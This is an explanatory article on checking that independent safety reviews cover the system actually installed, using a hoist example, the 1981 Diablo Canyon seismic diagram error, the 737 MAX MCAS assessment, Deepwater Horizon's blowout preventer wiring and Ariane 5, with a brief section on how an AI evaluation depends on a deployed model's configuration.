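# Checking that an independent safety review examines the system actually installed

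## Configurations, baselines and independent review

In an independent safety review, people outside a system's design team examine it and judge whether its safety claims hold. Nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and, more recently, AI models undergo such reviews. The reviewers do much of their work on stand-ins (drawings, calculations, computer models, test copies). Their conclusion then goes to people who operate the real system or live near it, and even a sound review doesn't protect them if it was of a different system.

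Take a workshop hoist, with numbers invented for the purpose. It has to lift loads of up to 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of one tonne, and the safety rule says that its cable must hold at least five times that. An engineer looks at the drawing, finds a steel cable 12 millimetres thick that breaks at 80 kilonewtons, divides 80 by 10 and reports a safety factor of eight. An outside reviewer repeats the sum and agrees. But the fitter who put up the hoist had run out of 12-millimetre cable and used 8-millimetre cable. Strength goes roughly with the square of the diameter, so this cable breaks at about 36 kilonewtons and the true factor is 3.6. Nobody got the arithmetic wrong. The calculation is correct, and it is about a machine that nobody built. (The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California had a real case in 1981, when engineers discovered that earthquake calculations for one reactor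 unit relied on a diagram of the other.)

A system's configuration is everything about it that can affect the safety claim: its parts, their layout, its software, its settings and the way people use it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard for the department's nuclear sites, defines it similarly, covering physical, functional and operational characteristics. The operational part is easy to forget. If the workshop starts lifting two tonnes, the hoist's safety factor drops from eight to four, which breaks the rule even if the hoist is built exactly as drawn.

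One hoist also exists in several versions at once, and people slip from one to another without noticing.

| Version | Where it is | For the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| As required | Standards, regulations, the contract | Holds five times a 10 kN load |
| As designed | The designer's drawings and specifications | A 12 mm cable that breaks at 80 kN |
| As analysed | The inputs and simplifications of a calculation, model or test | A flawless 12 mm cable under a steady load |
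| As documented | The drawings, parts lists and manuals that staff use now | Revision B of the drawing, 12 mm |
| As built | The workshop | An 8 mm cable |
| As operated | Daily use | The loads people really lift, the real setting of the overload switch |

The relevant comparison for judging a review is between the analysed configuration and the installed configuration. The analysed configuration is the system as the reviewer's model, calculation or test represents it. The installed configuration is the system as it physically exists and as people operate it. Any difference between them is a discrepancy, whether or not it affects safety. Some discrepancies are deliberate, because every analysis simplifies. For example, treating a varying load as steady may be reasonable.

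The phrase "as built" can be misleading because engineers also stamp it on drawings, and a stamp without an inspection doesn't show that the drawing matches the equipment. The U.S. Department of Energy reserves the phrase for documents that have been checked by physical inspection and match both the actual equipment and the design requirements. It uses "as-found" for a marked-up document that records what is actually there, including any mismatches.

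### Configuration management and baselines

Configuration management keeps a system's requirements, its documents and the physical system in agreement as they change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the standard picture in its 2010 report *Application of Configuration Management in Nuclear Power Plants*, which describes an equilibrium among the design requirements ("what needs to be there"), the documentation ("what we say is there") and the physical configuration ("what is actually there"). A plant is in equilibrium when these match and staff restore the match at once after any disturbance. Qualified people must also have authorised every change, and the records must let a reader tell the current configuration from past ones and trace the changes between them. According to GlobalSpec, EIA-649B, a configuration management standard for products of all sorts, calls for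 the same consistency between requirements, product information and the product, and allows simpler techniques for simpler products.

Any two of the elements can fail to match. Raising a reactor's power can change what the design has to withstand while the old calculations stay on file. A valve can be in the wrong position even when all the paperwork is correct. A pump can wear until it no longer delivers the flow the design needs, even though every drawing of it is still accurate. According to the IAEA, the most common event is a mismatch between a design drawing and an installed component.

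Either side of a mismatch may be wrong. The IAEA's procedure for restoring agreement is to check whether the requirements have to change, then whether the plant does, then whether the documents do, and finally to explain in writing why the result is acceptable. For the hoist, the engineer would go back to the calculation, see that 8-millimetre cable fails the rule, and replace the cable. If the fitter had used 16-millimetre cable instead, correcting the drawing might be enough, after a check that the thicker cable still winds properly on the drum.

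The IAEA reports that a "significant number" of events in its incident reporting system came from errors in configuration control, design, testing or documents, and that many findings of its visiting safety teams stem from weak configuration management. It gives no rate and groups design mistakes with mismatches between plant and documents, so this shows only that the problem is real and recurring. The report gives more specific reasons why old plants are vulnerable. Some suppliers handed over a finished plant without all of its design documents, and at some sites the original design principles have since been lost. After years of modifications, managers may not be confident that the documents describe the plant they have.

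For this purpose, the three-part picture has the weakness of not treating the safety analysis separately. The U.S. Department of Energy files analysis under documentation, with drawings and procedures. That is a sensible way to file it, but the safety calculation can rest on an old revision of the drawings even when the current drawings match the plant exactly, and checking drawings against equipment would not reveal the problem. An IAEA design requirement reproduced in the 2010 report addresses this gap by requiring the safety analysis to be consistent with the current or "as built" state of the plant.

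A baseline is the identified and dated set of documents, parts and software versions to which a review applies. For the hoist it might be revision B of the drawing, dated 3 March, the part number of the cable and version 2.1 of the controller software. A baseline doesn't freeze anything. People go on changing the hoist, but now somebody can list what has changed since 3 March and ask which of those changes touch the reviewer's conclusion. If the review just approves "the hoist", nobody can answer that. (The word has looser uses. The Department of Energy standard also speaks of a "baseline or minimum set" of equipment that a site must keep under control, which is a list of what to watch and contains no record of its state on any date.)

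### When a finding carries over

A finding about the analysed configuration holds for the installed one only if the two agree in every property on which the finding depends. Every review relies on this inference, usually without stating it.

The hoist is simple enough to show how this works. Write $d$ for the cable's diameter in millimetres and $L$ for the heaviest load in kilonewtons. The safety factor is then

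$$S = \frac{80}{L}\left(\frac{d}{12}\right)^2$$

and the analysed hoist, with $d = 12$ and $L = 10$, has $S = 8$. Now suppose that the installed hoist differs from it in one of these ways:

- The frame is yellow and the drawing shows grey. $S$ is still 8.
- The cable is 11 mm thick. $S$ is 6.7, and the hoist passes.
- The cable is 8 mm thick. $S$ is 3.6, and the hoist fails.
- The cable is right, but the workshop lifts 14 kN. $S$ is 5.7, and the hoist passes.
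- The cable is 11 mm thick and the workshop lifts 14 kN. $S$ is 4.8, and the hoist fails.

The paint is harmless because it isn't in the formula. Whether the 11-millimetre cable counts as agreement depends on what the reviewer found. A finding that the factor is eight is false of that hoist, but a finding that it is at least five is true. At a load of 10 kilonewtons, the factor is at least five for any cable thicker than about 9.5 millimetres, which includes both the 11- and 12-millimetre cables. A review that states its conclusion as a limit and records the margin therefore remains valid across more differences than one that reports a single number.

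The last case on the list combines two differences that are harmless separately but together reverse the result. Power plants have the same problem. The performance indicators in the IAEA report include advice to track small changes to the calculations of pipe stress, heat load and electrical load, because changes that individually leave the safety margin intact can together use it up. Anyone who clears discrepancies one at a time against the original analysis will miss their combined effect.

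Comparing hoists is harder than the formula suggests. It assumes a cable without rust, a load that doesn't jerk and a ceiling beam that holds, and two hoists with the same $d$ and $L$ could differ in any of those. Some relevant properties are outside the machine. In its standard, the U.S. Department of Energy advises sites to consider controlling equipment that merely stands near something important, because a change to the nearby equipment could damage the important item. The same standard reasonably doesn't count an identical replacement as a change, but somebody still has to establish that the replacement is identical. A 12-millimetre cable from another mill may be made of weaker steel. A difference that is harmless for one finding can also matter for another. The yellow paint doesn't affect the strength of the cable, but it might considerably affect how the hoist behaves in a fire.

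### Who the reviewers are, and what they check

In nuclear power, some outside reviewers are peers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) reviews new plants before they start up. Under its *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), the host organisation assesses itself while preparing for the visit. One purpose of the review is to give the host's chief executive an "independent accurate picture of operational readiness".

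Rail and defence projects use independent safety assessors. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), which four British professional bodies support, defines their work as judging, independently of anyone who designs, develops or operates the system, whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. In British rail, the Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) treats independent assessment as part of the risk management process, along with a hazard record and a demonstration that the system complies.

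That definition covers the system itself, so an assessor who reads only the documents has done only part of the job. Whether the assessor can do the rest depends partly on the contract. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), one of the four bodies, warns buyers in its *Guidance on the procurement of independent safety assessors* that safety may suffer if the contract does not permit an adequate assessment. A contract that pays for reading documents but leaves no time for inspecting the system would seem to have this problem.

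Outside evaluators of AI, the newest group, are government institutes, non-profit organisations and companies that test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often before its developer releases it. An AI evaluator typically sends questions over a network to a model on the developer's computers and gets answers back, whereas a nuclear peer reviewer can walk up to a pump and read its nameplate.

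Calling a review independent describes who does the checking, not what they check. A reviewer can check accuracy, which is whether the results follow from the inputs, and applicability, which is whether the inputs describe the installed system. A thorough check of accuracy may not cover applicability at all. The U.S. Department of Energy defines independent design verification as a check by someone other than the original designer, often with a different calculation method. A different method can catch a mistake in the first one, but if both calculations assume the same 12-millimetre cable, both will give a factor of eight. Two people working separately with unrelated methods can still share one wrong input, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation.

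Requirement 21 of IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (2016) obliges the operator of a nuclear facility to have its safety assessment independently verified before using the assessment or submitting it to the regulator. The verifiers must be suitably qualified and must not have produced the assessment. They combine an overall review with detailed spot checks of whatever most affects the radiation risk. The requirement covers the assessment, so a verifier could go a long way towards meeting it at a desk, though one who took the spot checks seriously would presumably want to see some of the equipment. The older design requirement that the IAEA reproduced in 2010 states more bluntly that the applicability of the analytical assumptions and methods "shall be verified".

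An independent review can also come too early to examine the installed system. The IAEA describes a thirteen-step procedure for modifying the Dukovany and Temelín nuclear plants in the Czech Republic, in which independent verification is the sixth step and installation is the tenth. The verifier can therefore check only the plan. The procedure also includes inspection and testing during installation, and a final evaluation of whether the change met its target, but these are separate steps that follow the verifier's approval. Confirming that workers installed the verified design requires another check after installation, such as a walkdown, an on-site inspection that compares the equipment with the drawings or the analysis inputs.

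### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system has a configuration too, though users cannot see most of it. Its core is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights at one point in training, so a single product name can cover several checkpoints over time. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company running the service places ahead of the user's messages. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or send email. Ordinary software around the model passes messages back and forth, controls when to call the model again and manages its memory. Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitors and account controls that limit what users can obtain. Inference settings control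 how much randomness goes into the model's answers, how long it may work on a problem and how precisely the computer does the arithmetic. The installed configuration of a hosted system is all of this together, as the company serves it to users.

As with the hoist, the parts that matter depend on the finding. The finding "The service blocks requests for help with a weapon" depends on the classifiers and the account controls at least as much as on the weights. "The model cannot complete this task" depends on the weights, the tools and the time limit, and a longer time limit alone might overturn it. AI has no equivalent of the hoist's formula, so nobody can calculate whether last month's result still holds under a new system prompt. The evaluator can run the test again, but only if someone tells them that the prompt has changed.

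## The Diablo Canyon error of 1981

The Diablo Canyon plant has two reactors, Unit 1 and Unit 2. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had to show the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, that the plant could withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the nearby Hosgri fault. On 22 September 1981 the NRC gave Unit 1 a licence to load fuel and run at up to 5% of full power. Six days later PG&E reported that part of the earthquake analysis for Unit 1 relied on a drawing of Unit 2.

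### Two mirror-image buildings

The two reactors share an auxiliary building, which stands between their containments (the sealed structures that enclose the reactors). The designers made the containments near mirror images to suit the shared building. Inside each containment, a circular concrete wall supports a crane. The annulus is the ring-shaped space, up to 18 feet wide, between this wall and the outer shell. Steel floors in the annulus support pipes, including those that would inject water into the reactor in an emergency and those that carry away leftover heat after shutdown. Five heavy fan coolers stand on a concrete floor above the pipes.

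To design a pipe support, an engineer needs to know how hard an earthquake would shake the pipe, and this depends on frequency. Imagine a row of weights on springs, all attached to one floor. A weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ has the natural frequency

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

and it bounces most when the floor shakes near that frequency. If someone shakes the floor with a given earthquake, notes the highest acceleration that each weight reaches and plots it against $f$, the resulting curve is the floor's response spectrum. An engineer who knows a pipe's natural frequencies can read the accelerations off the curve and work out the forces on its supports.

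Each place in a building has its own curve, because the structure damps some frequencies of the ground's motion and amplifies others. The fan coolers had the most influence on vertical shaking in the annulus, so the analysts modelled the steelwork as five frames that were supposed to line up with the five coolers. They calculated spectra for each frame. A piping designer then found the sector a pipe ran through and used the higher of the values for the frames on either side.

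This procedure works only if the frames on the diagram line up with the coolers. In a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Briefing on Diablo Canyon* (1981), staff laid the frame diagram over a plan of Unit 1, and the frame lines missed the coolers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pipe on the east side of the annulus would experience a peak of 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity) and a pipe on the west side 1 g. A mirror-image diagram swaps the two values, so the eastern supports have a third of the strength they need and the western supports have three times what they need. A pipe on the axis of symmetry still gets the right value. The staff told the commissioners that the real error also left some sectors under-designed and others over-designed, and that the largest sector seemed to be over-designed.

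Only the vertical analysis was affected. For horizontal shaking, the designers used the same motion all the way round each floor, so flipping the diagram changed nothing. This probably explains why one person could mix up the drawing for one direction and not the other, which the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, found strange.

### How it came to light

An engineer found the error while working on Unit 2. NRC Bulletin 79-14 required utilities to compare their installed piping with the layout assumed in its earthquake analysis, and PG&E had finished this for Unit 1 but not for Unit 2. The engineer raised a question about the spectra on Friday 25 September, three days after Unit 1 received its licence. Managers reviewed it on Saturday. On Sunday the committee assessing Unit 1's readiness for fuel decided to wait, because the error was in the unsafe direction. The plant superintendent telephoned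 the NRC's resident inspector the same day, before any fuel had been loaded into the reactor.

The completed check of Unit 1 had missed the error because it dealt with the hardware. Inspectors confirmed that pipes and supports were where the drawings showed them and that the analysis used the same layout. They didn't have to check the spectra used in that analysis. A pipe could therefore match its drawing and still have supports designed for the wrong amount of shaking.

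The NRC's own reviewers had missed the error too, even though they had given Diablo Canyon what one of them, Jim Knight, called a unique audit in this area. They followed the analysis from the ground motion onwards and sampled real problems to see whether PG&E had applied the methods it had promised. They didn't check whether the designer had picked the spectrum for the right place. Commissioner Peter Bradford summed up the missing check as "Did you use the right plan?" Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, said that finding an isolated slip at that level of detail could take thousands of man-years. That may be true of checking every number in a plant, but comparing one diagram with one floor plan takes much less work, and the staff did it with two transparencies at the briefing.

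At first it was unclear whether Unit 2 was also wrong. Edward Jordan of the NRC told the commissioners that somebody had mirrored the diagram, so that both units were incorrect. His colleague Darrell Eisenhut immediately corrected him, saying that PG&E had confirmed only that it used the Unit 2 layout for Unit 1, and hadn't yet told the NRC what it used for Unit 2. Later accounts put the error in Unit 1 alone. Robert L. Cloud Associates, one of the firms that later checked the plant, wrote in *Design Verification Program Seismic Service Related Contracts Prior to June 1978* (1982) that the spectra "were thought to be computed correctly" for Unit 2 and had been applied to the opposite-hand geometry of Unit 1. So Unit 2's spectra were probably right, but the wording is cautious and concerns how the analysts computed the spectra, not which ones the designers of Unit 2's piping selected.

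At the briefing, Denton suspected a fault in the hand-over between PG&E and its earthquake consultant, John A. Blume & Associates (later URS/Blume), because each had done some of the calculations. Robert L. Cloud Associates later traced the error to such a hand-over, in which a consultant had received a sketch of Unit 2's geometry labelled as Unit 1's. Only comparing the sketch with the building, or with another drawing of it, could have revealed the wrong label.

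### The suspension and the independent programme

In the first week the problem looked small. PG&E hoped to identify the affected systems and reanalyse them in about ten days, and Eisenhut thought the case might, like earlier ones, involve a lot of paperwork and very little physical change to the plant. Then the NRC's regional office inspected PG&E's design controls and found serious weaknesses, particularly in how they applied to the contractors who did earthquake work. Other wrong information could have got through, as the mislabelled sketch had.

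On 19 November 1981 the Commission issued Order CLI-81-30, which suspended the licence and required PG&E to set up an Independent Design Verification Program (IDVP). According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983), Phase I covered work done under earthquake-related service contracts before June 1978, and PG&E had to complete it to get the licence back. A staff letter of the same date added Phase II, which PG&E had to finish before the NRC would consider operation above 5% power. Phase II covered PG&E's own design work, other service contracts from before June 1978, and all later service contracts.

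PG&E proposed the companies for the independent review, and the NRC approved them after giving the Governor of California and the Joint Intervenors, a group of parties to the licensing case, a chance to comment. Teledyne Engineering Services managed the programme. Robert L. Cloud Associates checked the earthquake design, R. F. Reedy audited quality assurance, and Stone & Webster checked the rest of the design and later audited construction. When NRC staff doubted that the team knew enough about building structures, Teledyne hired two professors of civil engineering.

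The NRC judged independence by criteria that Palladino had set out in a letter to two congressmen. Competence came first, but the reviewers also had to give an objective technical judgement and could have had no earlier part in the work they were reviewing. Staff signed conflict-of-interest statements, and NRC inspectors read these and held confidential interviews, covering more than three-quarters of the people employed. The NRC looked further into three of Reedy's people because they had worked recently or extensively for Bechtel, the engineering company that PG&E brought in to help with repairs. It concluded that none had a continuing financial interest.

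The reviewers and PG&E also had to file a record of their exchanges, and meetings on matters of substance were open to the NRC and the other parties. The NRC admitted that PG&E's team had sometimes argued its case in ways that could look like an attempt to influence the reviewers, and had possibly done so improperly at a June 1983 meeting that no NRC staff attended. It judged that the reviewers hadn't given way. None of these precautions covered the numbers the reviewers worked from.

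Under the Phase I plan, Robert L. Cloud Associates would begin with engineering drawings, check them in the plant, and obtain or calculate all the data for each item independently of PG&E's analysis "to guard against common data errors". Its engineers would also use different computer programs. For each item in the sample, they would check whether the installation matched the design, whether the calculation was correct and whether it used the spectrum for the right place. In some cases they would also examine the method. They began by mapping what they called the seismic design chain, a record of who had passed which information to whom, because the original error had entered during one of those exchanges.

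The sample was small, and engineers chose it by judgement, which was later disputed. It included the auxiliary building, ten piping analyses, twenty pipe supports, three runs of small pipe about 150 feet long and twenty supports for electrical conduit. The selection favoured items important to public safety and was meant to cover every earthquake contractor and every area of the plant. If a stress in the new analysis differed from the original by more than 15%, or exceeded the permitted limit, more checking was required.

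Reviewers opened an "Error or Open Item" file whenever they had a doubt. Many of these files were closed as misunderstandings, and confirmed errors were sorted into four classes.

| Class | What the reviewers had found | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety equipment exceeds its design criteria or operating limits | A physical change or a new operating procedure |
| B | Safety equipment exceeds its design criteria or operating limits on the existing calculation | A more realistic calculation or a new test |
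| C | Someone engineered or installed safety equipment incorrectly, but it stays within its limits | No physical change |
| D | The error does not affect safety equipment | No physical change (the reviewers never used this class) |

The scheme recorded whether a discrepancy existed separately from how much it mattered. A class C error stayed on record even though the equipment passed, so reviewers could notice if the same harmless mistake kept turning up.

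### From a sample to a full re-check

At the September briefing, the NRC had wanted to know whether the diagram error was isolated. The wrong-spectrum mistake, at least, had happened more than once. Robert L. Cloud Associates reported that an early check of twenty calculations for the supports of electrical raceways (the trays and pipes that carry cables) found nine that used inapplicable spectra. PG&E began redoing all of the safety-related calculations for these supports.

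The analysis of the auxiliary building had gone out of date in another way. Blume analysed the building in 1971, 1977 and 1979, each time with the same building properties, which PG&E had computed from the 1970 layout. Even the 1979 analysis, a new calculation for a new earthquake requirement, used properties based on a nine-year-old layout. In the meantime, builders had put up ventilation buildings on either side of the fuel handling section, slotted some of its steel joints and added substantial cross-bracing. Robert L. Cloud Associates' *Interim Technical Report on Additional Verification and Additional Sampling* (1982) explains that the reviewers calculated the properties from drawings they had checked on site in 1982, and that this alone accounted for many of the differences from Blume's figures.

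Small discrepancies in the piping had uneven consequences. About 30 files concerned differences between the pipes in the plant and the records from the Bulletin 79-14 check, and most were minor. One record misrepresented a support that restrained its pipe in only one direction. Correcting it pushed the calculated stress at that point over the limit, and the discrepancy became a class A error. In another case, the analysts had left out the off-centre weight of a remotely operated valve, and again the corrected stress was too high. Robert L. Cloud Associates recommended that PG&E check the weight, orientation and modelling of every remotely operated valve and that the reviewers examine ten more piping analyses.

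Reedy's audits gave reason to expect further trouble. Of ten design organisations, including PG&E, five had no quality assurance manual or didn't apply one to this work, and only three had a programme that was acceptable in practice. PG&E received its construction permit in 1968, two years before the NRC's detailed quality assurance rules, which partly explains the gaps. The IDVP's rules required a larger sample of work from any contractor with a weak programme.

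Sampling is efficient as long as it finds few errors. Here each kind of error led to a further search, and in early 1982 PG&E stopped sampling in its own review and formed a joint project with Bechtel to re-check the earthquake design of all safety-related structures, systems and components. This covered most of what the IDVP would have sampled next, so the IDVP's main job became verifying PG&E's new analyses. By 30 June 1983 the reviewers had opened 321 files. The NRC called the effort unprecedented and compared its depth and scope to designing the plant again.

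The IDVP's building sample did not include the annulus, where the error had occurred, because it was already under separate scrutiny. As part of that scrutiny, the NRC hired Brookhaven National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, to make its own analysis. PG&E's original model had reduced eighteen real frames to five, treated the wall that supported them as perfectly rigid, and omitted the beams running round the ring from frame to frame. Brookhaven built a three-dimensional model with most of the steel members and found that the missing beams would vibrate in an earthquake and alter the spectra for the floors. Correcting the diagram's orientation would therefore have put the five frames in the right places but left the model too crude. The IDVP later agreed that five frames didn't adequately represent the two lowest steel floors.

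Brookhaven also found that the annulus twisted under horizontal shaking, which PG&E's original analysis had not considered, and that the model for the buried diesel tanks was inadequate and gave stresses substantially too low. Its calculated natural frequencies for two other piping systems generally agreed well with PG&E's. Brookhaven questioned how PG&E had smoothed its spectra, but the IDVP found the technique consistent with the plant's licensing criteria.

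Eisenhut had hoped for very little physical change, but by mid-1983, according to the NRC, PG&E had modified parts of the plant including the annulus steelwork, the fuel handling building, the intake structure, the turbine building, pipe supports and the main control board. Stone & Webster audited the work of two construction contractors, partly by inspecting selected components, and found nothing that required a physical change. In the areas it examined, the contractors had mostly built what the drawings showed, and the problems were in the analysis behind the drawings.

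### How far the reviewers relied on PG&E's data

Blume also reviewed its own work, using staff who had little or no part in the original analysis. URS/Blume's *Blume Internal Review* (1982) claims that this file review was as unbiased as an outside organisation's would have been. Even if that is right, all of the material came from PG&E's files or Blume's. The review also excluded the effect of changed spectra on equipment and piping, which is where the mirror-image error caused problems. One of the reviewers' 150 comments shows how limited the review was. It concerned the auxiliary building model, most of whose properties came from a PG&E computer program that had already produced wrong values for the masses. The reviewer recommended that PG&E verify the rest of the output.

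The IDVP went further, though not as far as its plan suggested. NRC staff found that the models and findings in the IDVP's report on the auxiliary building rested on information from three reports PG&E had supplied. The reviewers had used the same arrangement of masses as Blume. According to the NRC's *Staff Report Evaluation*, they had also taken the soil and rock properties directly from Blume's model, which the original programme allowed. Any error in those values would have been in both analyses. After questions from the NRC, the reviewers said that when they checked PG&E's new analyses, they would look into how the soil measurements had been collected and used.

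The reviewers calculated the weights and stiffnesses of the building themselves. Their calculations revealed the outdated layout and also settled a doubt in PG&E's favour. PG&E's and Blume's figures for the mass at one level had differed by 35%, and PG&E's file did not explain the difference. The reviewers' own figure came within 9% of the one in the analysis, so they closed the file.

The programme excluded some inputs, such as the earthquake motions at ground level, which the reviewers accepted because licensing boards had already approved them. After PG&E decided to redo everything, the IDVP picked its samples of the new structural analyses from an index of calculations that PG&E's project supplied. Sampling this way is practical, but it can't reveal calculations missing from the index.

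The IDVP's engineers did their own walkdown of the annulus to check the steelwork as built, and they concluded that Blume's revised model represented the joints realistically. They still hadn't finished reviewing the annulus by 30 June 1983, 21 months after the engineer's question about Unit 2. PG&E planned to treat floors with a natural frequency above 20 hertz as rigid, and it was stiffening the steel so that every floor would exceed that limit. The reviewers had not yet confirmed that the changes would achieve this. The NRC also wanted a justification for the 20-hertz limit, since the spectra for the Hosgri earthquake didn't level off until about 33 hertz.

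## Other ways an analysis and an installed system come apart

At Diablo Canyon, a mislabelled sketch put the wrong building into the analysis from the start. An analysis can also start with the right system and stop matching it later. Engineers may change the design after assessing it, workers may alter the equipment or wire it wrongly, or a designer may reuse a component in a new setting and rely on its old approval. A reviewer can still catch the difference, unless they accept the supplier's description without checking it. Official investigators have documented a case of each of these failures, though they never attributed the accident to a mismatch alone.

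### A design that changes after its assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. Because of how the new design handled, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on the MAX it read this angle from a single sensor. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false angle-of-attack readings set off MCAS repeatedly, and the crews could not recover.

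Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airliners seldom make, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing managers approved a redesign in March 2016. The new version also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

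The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements. Boeing had analysed single and multiple failures using Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

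Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment when it extended the system to low speeds, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. It had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's trim after each.

Both conclusions depended on quick pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within 4 seconds, so the stabiliser would have moved by

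$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

which the pilot should be able to overcome. At that rate, the original limit would have stopped a single activation after about two seconds, whatever the pilot did. Under the new limit an activation could continue for about nine seconds, so much more depended on the pilot's speed. The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the panel found no studies to support it. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. That was more than three years before the redesign, so the assumption about pilots was doubtful even for the original MCAS, and an updated assessment that kept it could still have reached the wrong answer.

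Some people at Boeing asked the right questions about MCAS. The House Committee found a December 2015 email in which an employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect the system. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that if a pilot was fighting MCAS, the aircraft could over time end up badly out of trim.

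The FAA had less chance to notice. It had originally kept for itself the approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, but handed both to Boeing's authorised staff in the last few months before certification. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

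Boeing disputes that it failed to inform the FAA. It told the committee that it had informed the agency of MCAS's wider operating range on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications covered the change. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the narrower function. These accounts can all be true, because someone can watch the new version fly without knowing that the safety assessment covers the old one.

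The certification rules also drew attention away from the angle-of-attack sensors. For an aircraft derived from an earlier model, the rules require an assessment only of what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require assessing them, even though they could affect MCAS. The panel recommended extending the assessment to areas that affect a change.

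It's hard to say how much the outdated assessment contributed to the crashes. The panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The House Committee blamed a series of faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient oversight. Relying on one sensor was dangerous in itself, and somebody could have corrected that without updating any document.

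### Equipment that departs from its drawings

The equipment can also change while the design on paper stays the same. For example, an electrician might move the workshop hoist's emergency brake to a different terminal without correcting the wiring diagram. The hoist would still work normally, but anyone who relied on the diagram to apply the brake would use the wrong terminal.

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and pipes on top of a deepwater well. In an emergency, it should clamp or cut the drill pipe and stop oil and gas from escaping. On 20 April 2010, the preventer beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon failed to seal a well in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), 11 people died and 17 were injured.

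The control systems on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer were not wired as the diagrams showed, though anyone relying on the design would have assumed they were. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical appendix to the investigation, covers wiring defects in one of the control pods and the history of changes to the automatic emergency sequence. It also reviews the manufacturer's factory test procedures, which were one chance to catch the wrong wiring.

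A reviewer can't tell from a correct diagram that a technician has crossed two wires. Somebody has to trace the wires, or operate each circuit and watch what moves, preferably before the preventer goes to the seabed. If the sequence has changed since the original design, the tester also needs the current version. A tester with an old version could reject good wiring or pass bad wiring.

The wiring probably did not decide the outcome. According to Business Insurance (2014), the Board concluded that the preventer failed because the drill pipe inside it was off-centre, so the device couldn't cut all the way through. It thought the preventer could probably have sealed the well despite the wiring faults if the pipe had not buckled. The preventer's failure was also only one of four that BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* analyses. The others were that the well lost its integrity,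 oil and gas entered it unnoticed, and they ignited on the rig. The case is therefore good evidence that a vital safety device can differ from its design without anyone correcting it, but not that such a difference causes disasters.

### A component that keeps its old analysis

The European rocket Ariane 5 used almost the same inertial reference system as its predecessor, Ariane 4. The system measures the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the active unit and its backup both shut down about 37 seconds after the launch sequence began. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

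According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in a part of the software that the flight did not need. Before lift-off, an alignment routine works out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. Launch teams had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The routine therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of the flight.

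One of the routine's results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 has a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the value was too large to fit. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

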